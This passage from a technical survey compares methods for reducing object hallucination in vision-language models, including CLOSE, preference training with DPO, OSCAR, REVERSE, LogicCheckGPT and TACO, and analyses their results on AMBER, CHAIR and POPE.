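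If a model writes "clock" because of the text it has already written, then showing it that text again should make it answer "yes" when asked about the clock. When Wang and Lai added the description back to their questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B changed their answer to "yes" for only 14% to 24% of the invented objects they had denied. The description did have some of the expected effect, since the share of invented objects that the models confirmed rose by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points, while the share for real objects moved by at most 2 points. Still, Wang and Lai conclude that the written text is not the main reason models write objects that they deny.

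The test is not decisive, because a yes-or-no question changes the task even when the whole description is in view. In these experiments, the model usually writes the likeliest next word, even if that word's probability is low. After "on the wall there is a", it might write "clock" at a probability of 20% because "mirror", "picture" and "shelf" divide much of the rest. To answer "yes" when asked about the clock, it has to rate a clock as more likely than not. The model could therefore write "clock" and then deny that there is one, even if earlier sentences had not misled it.

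Objects near the end of a description also seem to be harder to judge. Wang and Lai applied a single cut-off that rejected the 35% of mentions with the weakest "yes" answers. It wrongly rejected 5% to 18% of the real objects in the first fifth of the descriptions, but 30% to 50% of those in the last fifth. The questions contained none of the description, so the preceding text can't have influenced the answers. The late objects may be harder to see.

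### Turning answers into preferences

Chen and colleagues found that training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 descriptions by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, raised the share of its AMBER descriptions with an invented object from 31.2% to 62.7%. They argue that the weaker model learned to guess because it was trained to mention details it couldn't see. Length probably accounts for some of the increase, since Qwen3-VL-8B writes much longer descriptions. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented also rose, from 7.6% to 9.2%.

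OSCAR and Han and colleagues' method instead have the model compare its own descriptions. Both use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. For each pair, training minimizes

−log σ( β [ log( *p*(*y*⁺) / *p*₀(*y*⁺) ) − log( *p*(*y*⁻) / *p*₀(*y*⁻) ) ] )

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The model in training assigns probability *p* to an answer, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns it *p*₀. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference between the two terms. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start, even if both contain mistakes.

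Han and colleagues have the model write three descriptions of an image. A program extracts the object names and puts each into a template such as "Is there a knife in the image?", and the same model answers these questions. The researchers then compare the descriptions in pairs. They treat the one with fewer "no" answers as better and discard the pair if the counts are equal.

A check that misses most invented objects can be too unreliable for editing a single description but still rank descriptions well enough for training. Suppose one description contains one invented object and another contains four, and the model has an independent 39% chance of denying each. The worse description gets more "no" answers 72% of the time. The counts are equal 22% of the time, and those pairs are discarded. The ranking is wrong about 5% of the time, so 93% of the remaining pairs are ranked correctly. With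 real descriptions, the model also denies some real objects and may make related mistakes about the same picture.

Han and colleagues drew the description part of their data from 50,000 COCO images without captions or labels, and the question-answering part from 18,328 pairs of images and questions without the correct answers. Short answers contain too few claims to compare, so for each question the model first described the image with the question in mind and then answered. GPT-4 extracted claims about attributes and relations from this text and turned them into yes-or-no questions, which the model being trained answered. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the description part produced 26,720 preference pairs and the question-answering part produced 19,844.

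Training reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions that contained an invented object from 29.4% to 10.3%, while coverage (AMBER's Cover score) fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%. On a set of 300 COCO images, the share of flawed descriptions fell from 53.6% to 4.7%. RLAIF-V, an earlier method in which a 34-billion-parameter model judges the claims, reached 10.5% on the same test. With its larger judge, RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, which has harder questions about attributes, counting and relations. Its model gave unsupported answers to 32.3% of those questions, compared with 44.8% for Han and colleagues' model.

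The accuracy of the short answers seems to limit how much the model can learn from this method. When Han and colleagues also used questions about attributes and relations to rank descriptions, the share of descriptions with an invented object rose from 12.5% to 15.2%. In the hand check, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about a fifth to a quarter of these questions incorrectly.

Training also made the model more likely to say no. AMBER's questions about whether an object exists are all about absent objects, so a model that says no more often scores higher on them, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 91.7%. On questions about relations, where the correct answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. It correctly rejected more of the false relations (86.8%, up from 60.2%), but only 54.5% of its "no" answers were right, down from 72.0%. A newer model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B,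 improved on both kinds of question, so the method doesn't always have this side effect.

As with Chain-of-Verification, the gain is smaller on a stronger model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of flawed AMBER descriptions fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%.

### OSCAR's gate uses the answer key

OSCAR compares descriptions in more detail. It builds a tree of possible descriptions of each image, adding one sentence at a time. From each partial description the model samples several next sentences, and the search returns most often to branches that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, is best known from game-playing programs. Each sentence receives the score

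value = *P*("No") + *g* × *s* / 10

For the first term, the model sees the image and the new sentence and judges whether the sentence mentions objects that aren't in the image. *P*("No") is the probability it gives to "No", meaning the sentence mentions no such objects. For the second term, the model finishes the description, then rates the result from 0 to 10 for consistency, fluency and redundancy, which gives *s*. The gate *g* is 1 if the finished description mentions no invented objects and 0 otherwise.

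The search passes these scores back up the tree, so an early sentence loses value if it tends to lead to invented objects later. OSCAR then pairs the best complete description with the worst, and sentences along the best path with their weakest alternatives. Each round of training uses 120,000 pairs, and the improved model generates the pairs for the next round.

After three rounds, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S had fallen from 49.0% to 27.6% and its CHAIR-I from 14.3% to 8.2%. The 13-billion-parameter version's CHAIR-S fell from 44.8% to 5.4%. The gate uses a program, not the model's judgement, to compare the objects in the finished description with COCO's labels, although Chen and colleagues present OSCAR as a way for a model to correct itself. CHAIR makes much the same comparison, so OSCAR trains the model on something very close to the test.

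The gate contributes a lot. After one round, CHAIR-S was 32.0% with every component and 45.6% without the gated score, only 3.4 points below the untrained model. Without the sentence scores it was 44.0%, so the labels also achieved little on their own. It is hard to tell how much the model itself contributed, because a comparison version with the same detection reward but a simpler search reached 38.4%.

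AMBER is a somewhat more independent test, since it has its own images and a longer list of objects. On AMBER, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of flawed descriptions fell from 31.2% to 17.2%, but its coverage also fell, from 49.6% to 45.7%. Han and colleagues' model lost less coverage and ended with fewer flawed descriptions, without any object labels.

### Catching a phrase before the description continues

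Preference training changes how a model writes but leaves no check in place afterwards. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, train a model to flag doubtful phrases as it writes and to try again. Their system, REVERSE, uses markers added to the model's vocabulary rather than asking a question. One marker opens a phrase, and one of two others closes it, labeling it as confident or unconfident.

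To teach the model when to use them, Wu and colleagues took the 665,000 samples that LLaVA-1.5 was originally trained on and made wrong versions of the answers. Simple rules altered yes-or-no answers, counts and similar cases, and GPT-4o-mini altered most of the longer answers, for example changing "a red plastic cup" to "a green glass bottle". The resulting 1.3 million samples contain 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million wrong ones. As in the question-answering experiments by Altinisik and colleagues, the training objective skips the wrong words.

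At the end of each phrase, REVERSE checks the probability of the unconfident marker. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the model goes back to the last confident phrase and tries again with more random word choices and a hint in the prompt that lists the suspect phrases. After ten failed attempts it goes back to the start of the sentence, and after fifty it keeps the text and warns the user.

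Retrying accounts for almost all of the drop in flawed descriptions. Training alone lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object from 36.4% to 36.3%, and retrying lowered it to 30.4%. The default threshold is only 0.003 because the probability of the unconfident marker stays low even when the model is inventing something. This may be because the wrong phrases in the training data don't closely resemble the model's own mistakes. Replacing a red cup with a green bottle, for example, contradicts the picture, while a model tends to invent things that would fit it.

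CLOSE, Wang and Lai's system for blocking words during writing, uses direct questions without changing the model's weights. It compares the probability of "yes" for each new object with the probabilities for objects in earlier images, and rejects the object if it falls in the lowest 20% (or another share the user chooses).

Ranking is necessary because the probabilities are distributed so differently across models. To refuse 35% of mentions, the cut-off must be 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Ranking also lets CLOSE refuse an invented object the model has confirmed, if the "yes" was weaker than usual. With about three or four questions per image, writing the COCO descriptions took 7% to 20% longer.

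### Fewer inventions, fewer real objects

All of these methods have results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER. The baseline scores differ, probably because the prompts and settings differ, so each method's change from its baseline is more informative than its final score.

| Method | Descriptions with an invention | Coverage | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR, three rounds | 31.2% → 17.2% | 49.6% → 45.7% | COCO object labels |
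| Han and colleagues | 29.4% → 10.3% | 51.4% → 50.2% | GPT-4 writes some of the questions |
| REVERSE, default | 36.4% → 30.4% | 51.0% → 52.2% | Existing correct answers, plus wrong ones from rules and GPT-4o-mini |
| REVERSE, strict | 36.4% → 10.2% | 51.0% → 26.9% | The same |
| CLOSE, refusing 20% | 36.0% → 9.6% | 51.7% → 50.3% | Labelled images for choosing settings |
| CLOSE, refusing 50% | 36.0% → 1.8% | 51.7% → 35.5% | The same |

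Han and colleagues' method comes closest to pure self-supervision. For descriptions, it needs only unlabelled images and a program that finds nouns, but for questions it relies on GPT-4 to extract the claims, though not to judge whether they are true. CLOSE needs no labels when it runs, but Wang and Lai used 1,160 labelled images to choose which of the model's layers to read. OSCAR and REVERSE are more strongly supervised, because both learn from data that marks what is right or wrong.

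CLOSE at its mildest setting and Han and colleagues' method have almost the same results, with about one flawed description in ten and coverage of about 50%. Both depend mainly on the model's answers about whether objects exist. REVERSE can match that share of flawed descriptions only at its strict threshold, which nearly halves coverage. REVERSE also becomes more cautious when answering questions. On HaloQuest, a set of difficult image questions, its accuracy on questions that the image can't answer rose from 10.7% to 26.9% at the default threshold and 58.8% at the strict one. On questions that are answerable but visually hard, its accuracy fell from 39.5% to 31.5% at the default threshold and 18.7% at the strict one.

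Each further reduction in invented objects brings a larger loss than the one before. Wang and Lai ran CLOSE on the same 500 COCO images at four refusal rates, and comparing the runs shows what each step gained and lost.

| Share of mentions refused | Further inventions removed | Further real objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 248 | 50 |
| 20% to 30% | 91 | 94 |
| 30% to 40% | 57 | 132 |
| 40% to 50% | 16 | 136 |

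The first step removes five invented objects for every real object lost. The second removes about one for every real object lost, and the last loses more than eight real objects for each invented one it removes. Few users would want to go past 20% unless a false object were much worse for them than a missing one.

Han and colleagues' ranking has a similar bias towards saying less, because a description that names few objects gives the model few chances to answer "no". They tried dividing the number of "no" answers by the number of claims, but this left more inventions. In another test, they dropped every pair in which the preferred description made fewer claims than its rival, which removed 53% of the pairs. Training on the remaining pairs raised coverage to 57.8%, from 51.0% in the untrained model, but 25.9% of descriptions contained an invention, compared with 10.3% after training on all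 the pairs. They chose the version with fewer inventions. The other version may be better for someone who wants a full description, since it beats the original model on both measures.

### Inventions that the model confirms

None of this helps much when the model confirms its own invention. In Han and colleagues' method, a confirmed invention adds nothing to the count of "no" answers, so training does not discourage it. They acknowledge that the method misses many inventions for this reason. Their trained model also struggles with counting and reading. When asked about a parking meter that charged $4 an hour, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B answered $4.20. The trained version answered $7.23 and added that the price was displayed in the meter's instructions.

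The model's internal activity may contain information that its answers don't. CLOSE uses it through a second check, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers, at the moment it writes an object's name. To avoid using labels, Wang and Lai train this classifier on rough guesses based on four signals:

- how little the hidden state changes when a plain grey image replaces the photograph
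- how unusual the state is compared with those for earlier objects
- how far the text has drifted from the directions that represent the image
- how undecided the model is about its next word

The objects that look most suspicious on these signals serve as examples of invented objects, and the least suspicious half serve as examples of real ones.

This second check is good at finding confident mistakes. Among objects that the models had confirmed, it placed 68% to 82% of the invented ones in the riskiest 35% of all mentions, but only 17% to 29% of the real ones. When LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 20% of mentions, using questions alone left 210 invented objects and lost 76 real ones. Adding the classifier reduced these numbers to 183 and 50.

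At higher refusal rates the classifier adds less, because the questions alone remove most inventions. Wang and Lai compared the questions alone with the questions and classifier combined, using descriptions the models had already written. They refused half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's mentions and 35% of the other three models' mentions. On 1,000 COCO images, the combined check let through 22 fewer inventions across all four models, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 39. On 160 AMBER images it let through 8 fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

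## LogicCheckGPT asks from object to attribute and back

To check whether a clock mentioned in a model's draft is really in the image, LogicCheckGPT, the system in *Logical Closed Loop*, has the model describe the clock, then asks which objects in the image fit each part of the description. If the clock rarely appears in the answers, the system removes it from the draft. Asking only "Is there a clock in the image?" would miss an invented clock whenever the model answered yes. The check uses only text prompts, so it needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

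### A clock that comes back and a person who doesn't

GPT-3.5, which receives only text and not the image, handles the steps between the questions. It first lists the objects in the draft. For each object, the vision-language model gets a prompt such as "Could you please describe the clock in the image?" and replies in free text, since no fixed list of attributes would suit both a dining table and a person. GPT-3.5 splits the reply into short statements with one attribute each, and replaces the object's name with "the object" so that the next question doesn't reveal it. It then fits each attribute into a template that begins "Could you tell me all the objects that". For the clock, this produces a question asking for all the objects on the side of a building. The system asks for up to three descriptions of each object to try to get at least five attributes.

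The vision-language model answers these reversed questions, and GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer includes the original object. The closure rate of an object *o* is the share of answers that do:

*S*(*o*) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of reversed questions, and each *x* is 1 if the answer includes the object and 0 if it doesn't. If *S*(*o*) is below a threshold λ, GPT-3.5 rewrites the draft to remove the object. The paper's introduction states this rule backwards, but its method section and examples all show GPT-3.5 removing objects with a low *S*(*o*).

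In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a crowd of yellow and blue umbrellas in front of a building. It correctly mentioned a clock but also mentioned a person who wasn't in the image. The table shows the reversed questions for both.

| Object under test | "All the objects that…" | Objects in the answer | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | are on the side of a building | clock, umbrellas, awnings | 1 |
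| Clock | are above the entrance | clock, umbrellas, flags | 1 |
| Clock | are large and prominent | clock, umbrellas | 1 |
| Clock | are functional and decorative | umbrellas, potted plants, clock | 1 |
| Person | are standing near buildings under white umbrellas | clock, potted plant, umbrellas | 0 |
| Person | have faces that are not visible | clock, window, building | 0 |
| Person | seem to be part of the scene | building with a clock, umbrellas | 0 |
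| Person | might be someone walking by | person | 1 |

The clock scores 4/4 = 1 and the person 1/4 = 0.25. The threshold for LLaVA-1.5 is 0.4, so LogicCheckGPT keeps the clock and removes the person. The only answer that led back to the person came from a question containing the word "someone", which leaves few other possible answers.

The clock also appears in three of the four answers about the person. LLaVA-1.5 named it when asked for objects whose faces are not visible, a description that fits a wall clock poorly. At least in this picture, the model seems to list the same few prominent objects whatever attribute it is given. The check may therefore rely less on logic than on repeatedly asking the model what is in the image and removing whatever it doesn't mention again. That could still be a good test. To separate the two explanations, one could test the clock with questions made from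 another object's attributes and see how much its closure rate falls, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a control.

### Four premises

The case for the method rests on four premises:

1. When a model describes an object that is in the image, it gives attributes that the object has.
2. Asked for everything with one of those attributes, the model includes the object.
3. When a model describes an invented object, it borrows attributes from other things in the image or makes them up.
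4. Asked for everything with a borrowed or made-up attribute, the model doesn't name the invented object.

The first two imply that the reversed questions lead back to real objects, and the other two imply that they don't lead back to invented ones. An example with mPLUG-Owl, an open model from 2023, closely fits the second pair. The picture shows a pink teddy bear hanging in a tree, but the model also mentioned a parked car. When asked to describe the car, it replied that the car was pink and hanging from a tree branch. When asked the reversed questions, it named the teddy bear and never the car, so the car's closure rate was 0.

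The premises don't have to hold every time. Suppose a real object reappears in 70% of answers and an invented one in 20%, and the answers are independent. With five questions, the threshold then determines how many real and invented objects pass the check.

| Threshold λ | Returns needed out of five | Real objects kept | Invented objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 97% | 26% |
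| 0.6 | 3 | 84% | 6% |

The assumption that the answers are independent is doubtful, because they all come from the same model looking at the same picture. If they were independent, going from five questions to ten at λ = 0.4 would cut the share of invented objects kept from 26% to 12%. Wu and colleagues found only marginal improvement beyond five attributes, as one would expect if the model names some invented objects again however often it is asked. However, their test didn't go far past five.

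The first premise fails when the model correctly identifies an object but gets its details wrong. In the earlier kitchen example, the model called a grey refrigerator white. If a reversed question then asked for all the white objects, the answer might leave out the refrigerator, and a few such mistakes could remove a real refrigerator from the description. Asking its colour directly would have corrected the claim. This problem could be common, since *H-POPE* (2024), a benchmark that asks about objects and then their attributes, found that models make more mistakes on attributes than on objects. LogicCheckGPT does not correct colours or other details of the objects it keeps.

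The model can also leave a real object off its list when asked which objects have a given attribute. The word "all" in the template guards against this. When Wu and colleagues tried simpler wording, such as "What is red in the image?", accuracy fell, though in several cases it stayed above that of the unchecked model. Even when asked for all the objects, the model can easily omit a small one in the background.

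A model sometimes invents an object by misreading something in the picture, whereas the third premise assumes that an invention has no basis there. *GHOST* (2025) describes a way to alter images until a model reports an absent object. In 89% of responses, people who looked at the altered images agreed that the object was absent. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced arguments that the object was present. Images made for Qwen2.5-VL also misled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time. These images were engineered and nobody ran LogicCheckGPT on them, but if part of a picture looks like a clock to the model, it will probably list a clock when asked for "all the objects on the wall".

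*When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) provides similar evidence from ordinary photographs. It examines yes-or-no questions about attributes and compares the image's contribution to each answer with what the model would expect without the image. The image's contribution better explained individual wrong "yes" answers. Language habits helped predict how often models wrongly accepted colours, but not materials. Reversing the question can get around a model's habit of agreeing, but it doesn't correct a misreading of the image.

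Premise 4 fails when the attribute reveals the object. MiniGPT-4, another 2023 model, invented trees behind a tennis court and described them as having lush green leaves and branches that stretch out from their trunks. GPT-3.5 had removed the word "trees", but hardly anything else has branches and a trunk, so the trees passed the check. A vague attribute can also lead the model back to an invented object. If the model wrote "clock" because clocks often hang on kitchen walls, a question about what hangs on the wall may produce the same guess. In both cases, the check is more likely to pass typical inventions, and readers are least likely to doubt the most typical ones.

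A high closure rate is therefore evidence that an object is in the image, but this evidence is weaker the more often invented objects also close the loop. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) treats the correctness and the consistency of a language model's answers separately. *ReLoop* (2025) trains models using loop closure together with two other checks. The training rewards an answer if the original question can be rebuilt from it and the image, but it also compares a caption based on the answer with the image and checks whether the model attended to the right regions.

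### Describing something that isn't there

Asking the model to describe the clock presupposes that there is one. If there isn't, the model has to notice the false premise without being prompted, as *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) points out. Some benchmarks make this harder by deleting an object from a photograph while leaving surroundings that still suggest it should be there. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) generates false-premise questions automatically by replacing a true detail of an image with a false one.

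Describing a clock that isn't in the image is a failure for most uses of a model, but LogicCheckGPT depends on it, because the made-up description supplies the attributes for the reversed questions. Wu and colleagues counted the attributes in each description across 300 POPE questions in the adversarial setting and found that the 2023 models supplied many.

| Model | Attributes per real object | Attributes per absent object |
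|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 3.97 | 3.51 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.58 | 6.32 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.41 | 5.38 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 4.35 | 3.85 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between descriptions, which has a standard deviation of more than one attribute for every model. LLaVA-1.5 described absent objects in about as much detail as real ones, so neither a reader nor a checking program can tell from the amount of detail whether an object exists.

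Some newer models still accept the premise. Three systems in *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026), all built on *Qwen3.5-9B*, were trained only on questions about objects that were present. In the paper's examples, they described a bicycle when the picture showed a scooter. Another version, trained to describe whatever was visible, identified the scooter and rejected the question. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. If a model rejects the premise, LogicCheckGPT has no attributes to work with, so *n* is 0 and the closure rate is undefined. But the refusal already answers the question, so a sensible version would count it as a rejection and skip the remaining steps.

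### Four models, 300 questions each

Wu and colleagues' main test used 50 images and 300 questions in each POPE setting, and half the questions were about absent objects. Accuracy and F1 together determine how many present and absent objects each model accepted. The table gives the results for the adversarial setting.

| Model | Accuracy | Absent objects accepted, of 150 | Present objects accepted, of 150 |
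|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.67% → 82.00% | 147 → 29 | 149 → 125 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.67% → 82.67% | 61 → 10 | 129 → 108 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.33% → 90.00% | 40 → 9 | 140 → 129 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.67% → 89.00% | 20 → 4 | 130 → 121 |

mPLUG-Owl's 31-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the model had answered "yes" to 296 of the 300 questions. Almost any check that rejected some of those answers for a good reason would have helped. Reversed questions avoid this bias whether or not the logic of the loop is sound.

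The gains shrink on the better models because those models had fewer wrong answers to remove, not because the check got worse. If the check only turned "yes" into "no", it removed 80% of mPLUG-Owl's wrong "yes" answers, 84% of MiniGPT-4's, 78% of LLaVA-1.5's and 80% of Qwen-VL-Chat's, so the false acceptance rate *f* was around 0.2 for all four. The true acceptance rate *a* was about 0.84 for the first two models and 0.92 to 0.93 for the others.

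An *f* of 0.2 is low for objects that the model had just confirmed when asked directly. Wang and Lai's direct questions gave 0.38 to 0.56, but for objects that the models had invented. The absent objects here came from POPE, and a model may be more likely to name an object again if it wrote that object into its own description unprompted.

The check also removes real objects, which limits how much it can help a fairly accurate model. At LLaVA-1.5's removal rates, it would remove as many real objects as invented ones once about 91% of the objects in a draft were real. LLaVA-1.5 was close to this point in the random POPE setting, where absent objects are easier to reject and about 93% of its "yes" answers were already right. The check removed eight wrong "yes" answers and seven right ones, raising accuracy from 93.00% to 93.33%, a gain of one question in 300.

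For Qwen-VL-Chat in the adversarial setting, the check fixed 16 wrong answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, so these 300 questions don't show that the method helps this model. For LLaVA-1.5 the split was 31 to 11, which is much less likely to arise by chance.

SelfCheckGPT, an older method, looks for disagreement between repeated answers. Wu and colleagues adapted it to images, and it raised LLaVA-1.5 to 88.67%, only four questions behind LogicCheckGPT. On mPLUG-Owl it reached just 66.67%. They argue that it struggles when a model is overconfident, which makes sense because a model that always answers "yes" produces no disagreement to detect. The reversed questions add most where repetition fails for this reason. On LLaVA-1.5, at least in the adversarial setting, repetition alone provides most of the benefit.

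### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is 0.4 for mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA-1.5, and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat. Wu and colleagues searched values from 0 to 0.9 and don't mention using separate images to choose among them. They plot accuracy at each threshold on POPE's adversarial and popular settings. The popular setting uses absent objects that are common across the whole image collection. If they chose the thresholds on the test questions, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

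The effect is probably modest, because with five questions the closure rate can take only six values. Wu and colleagues gave the best thresholds as 0.3 for mPLUG-Owl and 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5 in an earlier version of the paper, which reports the same POPE scores. With exactly five questions, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 both require two returns, and 0.5 requires three.

Applying the method to a new model requires finding a threshold for it using images with known contents, so the check needs a small amount of supervision. The low threshold for MiniGPT-4, 0.2, also bears on the second premise. At that setting, one return in five questions is enough to keep an object, yet the check still rejected 21 real objects that the model had originally accepted.

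### GPT-3.5 does worse when it chooses the questions

Wu and colleagues also tried FreeCheck, a free-form interrogation. They gave GPT-3.5 the claim that an object was in the image and told it to test the claim by questioning the vision-language model, starting with the object's attributes. GPT-3.5 could ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before giving a verdict. The setup resembles LM vs LM, the cross-examination method that had worked on text.

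Letting GPT-3.5 choose the questions worked worse than the fixed sequence on most of the models. When the object was real, GPT-3.5 often drifted to other objects mentioned in the answers. When the object was invented, its questions were often so simple that the model being checked could go along with them, and GPT-3.5, which couldn't see the picture, took the replies as confirmation. The fixed sequence avoids both problems by keeping to one object and requiring the model to name it again from its attributes.

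Another variant kept the reversed questions but dropped the closure rate, and instead had GPT-3.5 decide whether the answers were consistent. It improved on the unchecked models, but by less than the version with the simpler question wording. The exception was Qwen-VL-Chat, where only the full method helped.

Part of the advantage may come from tuning the cut-off rather than from the questions. LogicCheckGPT produces a number, so Wu and colleagues could pick the cut-off that worked best for each model. Both variants that rely on GPT-3.5's judgement produce only a verdict, with no cut-off to tune. A fairer comparison would ask GPT-3.5 to rate its confidence, then tune a cut-off for that rating too.

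Replacing GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-13B, an open text model, as the helper lowered LLaVA-1.5's adversarial accuracy from 90.00% to 87.33%. The check was more lenient with Vicuna-13B. Of the objects LLaVA-1.5 had accepted, it kept all 140 real ones but caught only 12 of the 40 absent ones. Wu and colleagues trace the failures to two steps, finding objects in the text and matching the answers.

GPT-3.5 seems to make matching errors too. In the paper's example of an invented dining table, the printed closure rate is 0, but one of the four answers names a table and a chair, and the matching prompt treats "table" and "dining table" as the same. The rate should have been 0.25, which would still fail the 0.4 threshold used there but would pass a threshold of 0.2.

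### From a rejected object to a rewritten description

POPE tests one-word answers. To test whole descriptions, Wu and colleagues used 50 COCO images and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model, score the texts from 1 to 10 for accuracy and relevance. Accuracy rose from 3.44 to 4.32 for mPLUG-Owl, from 5.00 to 6.02 for MiniGPT-4, from 5.22 to 6.50 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 8.36 to 8.58 for Qwen-VL-Chat. Relevance stayed level or rose slightly. GPT-4V was instructed to focus on hallucinations when scoring accuracy and on whether the text followed the request when scoring relevance. It was not asked to check for missing objects, so the test doesn't measure how much true content the descriptions lost.

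The rewriting step can introduce new errors. GPT-3.5 is instructed to remove rejected objects, but in the published examples it often writes that they are absent instead. After the check rejected the people and handbags in a picture of a motorcycle, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were no people or handbags in the scene. For the picture with the teddy bear, it wrote that there were no other objects around the tree, a broader claim than the check had tested. A denial is harmless if the rejection is right, but if the rejection is wrong, it replaces a true claim with a false one, whereas a deletion would only leave the description incomplete.

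The procedure is also slow. A description with five objects requires at least five further descriptions and, if each object has five attributes, 25 answers to reversed questions. It also requires more than 30 calls to GPT-3.5 to extract attributes, write questions and match answers. Asking directly whether each object is present would take five short answers.

### What the rates would mean for newer models

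The four models all date from 2023, and in some settings later models make fewer errors for the check to correct. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL, unaided, scored 90.67% accuracy on POPE in the random setting and 87.27% in the adversarial one. The adversarial score is barely higher than the 86.67% that Qwen-VL-Chat scored on Wu and colleagues' smaller sample, so at least one newer generation still had trouble with questions about plausible objects that weren't in the image.

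*SAVAA* (2026) reports unaided scores for even newer models, averaged over three image collections. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted about 91% of present objects in both settings below, but its acceptance of absent objects rose from about 5% when they were chosen at random to 14% when they were popular ones. InternVL3.5-8B accepted about 27% of the popular absent objects. A rough projection can assume that LogicCheckGPT would remove 80% of the wrong "yes" answers and 7% of the right ones, as it did for Qwen-VL-Chat.

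| Per 300 questions | Wrong "yes" answers removed | Right "yes" answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, random | 6 | 10 | −1 point |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, popular | 17 | 10 | +2 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B, popular | 32 | 10 | +7 points |

A newer model might list objects more completely and so lose fewer real ones to the check. But its remaining mistakes might be ones it repeats however it is asked, and then the check would catch fewer than 80% of them. POPE can't settle this because it never asks for attributes. A multi-round benchmark also named *GHOST*, unrelated to the altered images, comes closer. It tests 20 models on 38,072 questions, using true and false statements about the same object, its attributes and its relations to other things. Because the benchmark includes the correct answers, a model gets no credit for being consistently wrong.

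## TACO breaks a description into yes-or-no questions

TACO, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025 and described more fully in 2026, checks the colours, quantities, positions and actions in a description as well as whether the objects exist. LogicCheckGPT can remove an invented clock, but it can't correct the colour of a real refrigerator. TACO turns each statement into a yes-or-no question, asks it in several wordings, and keeps the answer that the model gives most often or most confidently.

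A helper model, Claude 3 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, does everything except answer the questions. It first breaks the draft into single facts about entities, attributes and relations. In the kitchen example, these would be that there is a refrigerator, that it is white, that there is a clock, and that the clock is on the wall. The helper then turns each fact into a positive question that makes sense by itself, such as "Is the refrigerator white?", and writes nine paraphrases of it that keep the object names. The vision-language model answers these from the image, and the helper, which never sees the image, rewrites the draft to fit the answers. For these four facts, the check takes 36 answers from the vision-language model and six calls to the helper.

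Splitting the draft this finely means the colour can be rejected while the refrigerator is kept. But a "no" only tells the helper that the refrigerator isn't white. The helper's instructions forbid new information, so it can delete the colour but can't replace it with "grey", as it could if that were the answer to an open question. Because each question stands alone, the answers can also contradict each other. If the model denies that there is a clock but agrees that the clock is on the wall, the helper has to resolve the conflict without the picture.

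### Three votes to two

TACO has two ways of measuring confidence. Let *n* be the number of wordings. For each wording *i*, *m*ᵢ is 1 if the model's answer matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to its answer. The two scores are

vote confidence = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) / *n*

probability confidence = (*m*₁*p*₁ + *m*₂*p*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*p*ₙ) / *n*

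Suppose the model answers five wordings of the clock question like this:

| Question | Answer | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a clock in the image? | Yes | 0.55 |
| Can you see a clock in the image? | Yes | 0.60 |
| Does the image show a clock? | Yes | 0.55 |
| Is a clock present in the image? | No | 0.90 |
| Does a clock appear in the image? | No | 0.95 |

The majority answer is "yes", with a vote confidence of 3/5 = 0.6 and a probability confidence of (0.55 + 0.60 + 0.55)/5 = 0.34. The probability confidence for "no" is higher, at (0.90 + 0.95)/5 = 0.37. Scoring by votes therefore keeps the clock in the description, while scoring by probabilities removes it.

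The second formula presumably compares the average probability of "yes" with that of "no". As written, it scores only the majority answer and could never overturn a vote, but Liu and colleagues describe averaging the probability of each answer, and the probability version and voting get different scores on POPE. The probability version beat voting in every POPE comparison, by 0.1 to 1.4 points of accuracy, but it needs access to the model's probabilities.

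The rewriting prompt describes the winning answers as "ground truth" and doesn't mention confidence, so a three-to-two vote seems to look the same to the helper as a unanimous one. The prompt does instruct the helper to revise only when the evidence is specific and directly relevant.

### More help for LLaVA than for CogVLM2

TACO helped all three models tested on AMBER's descriptions. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates of *a* and *f* for mentioned objects, based on the fall in coverage and in the share of mentioned objects that were invented. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B come from the voting version and the others from the probability version.

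| Model | Descriptions with an invention | Coverage | *a* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
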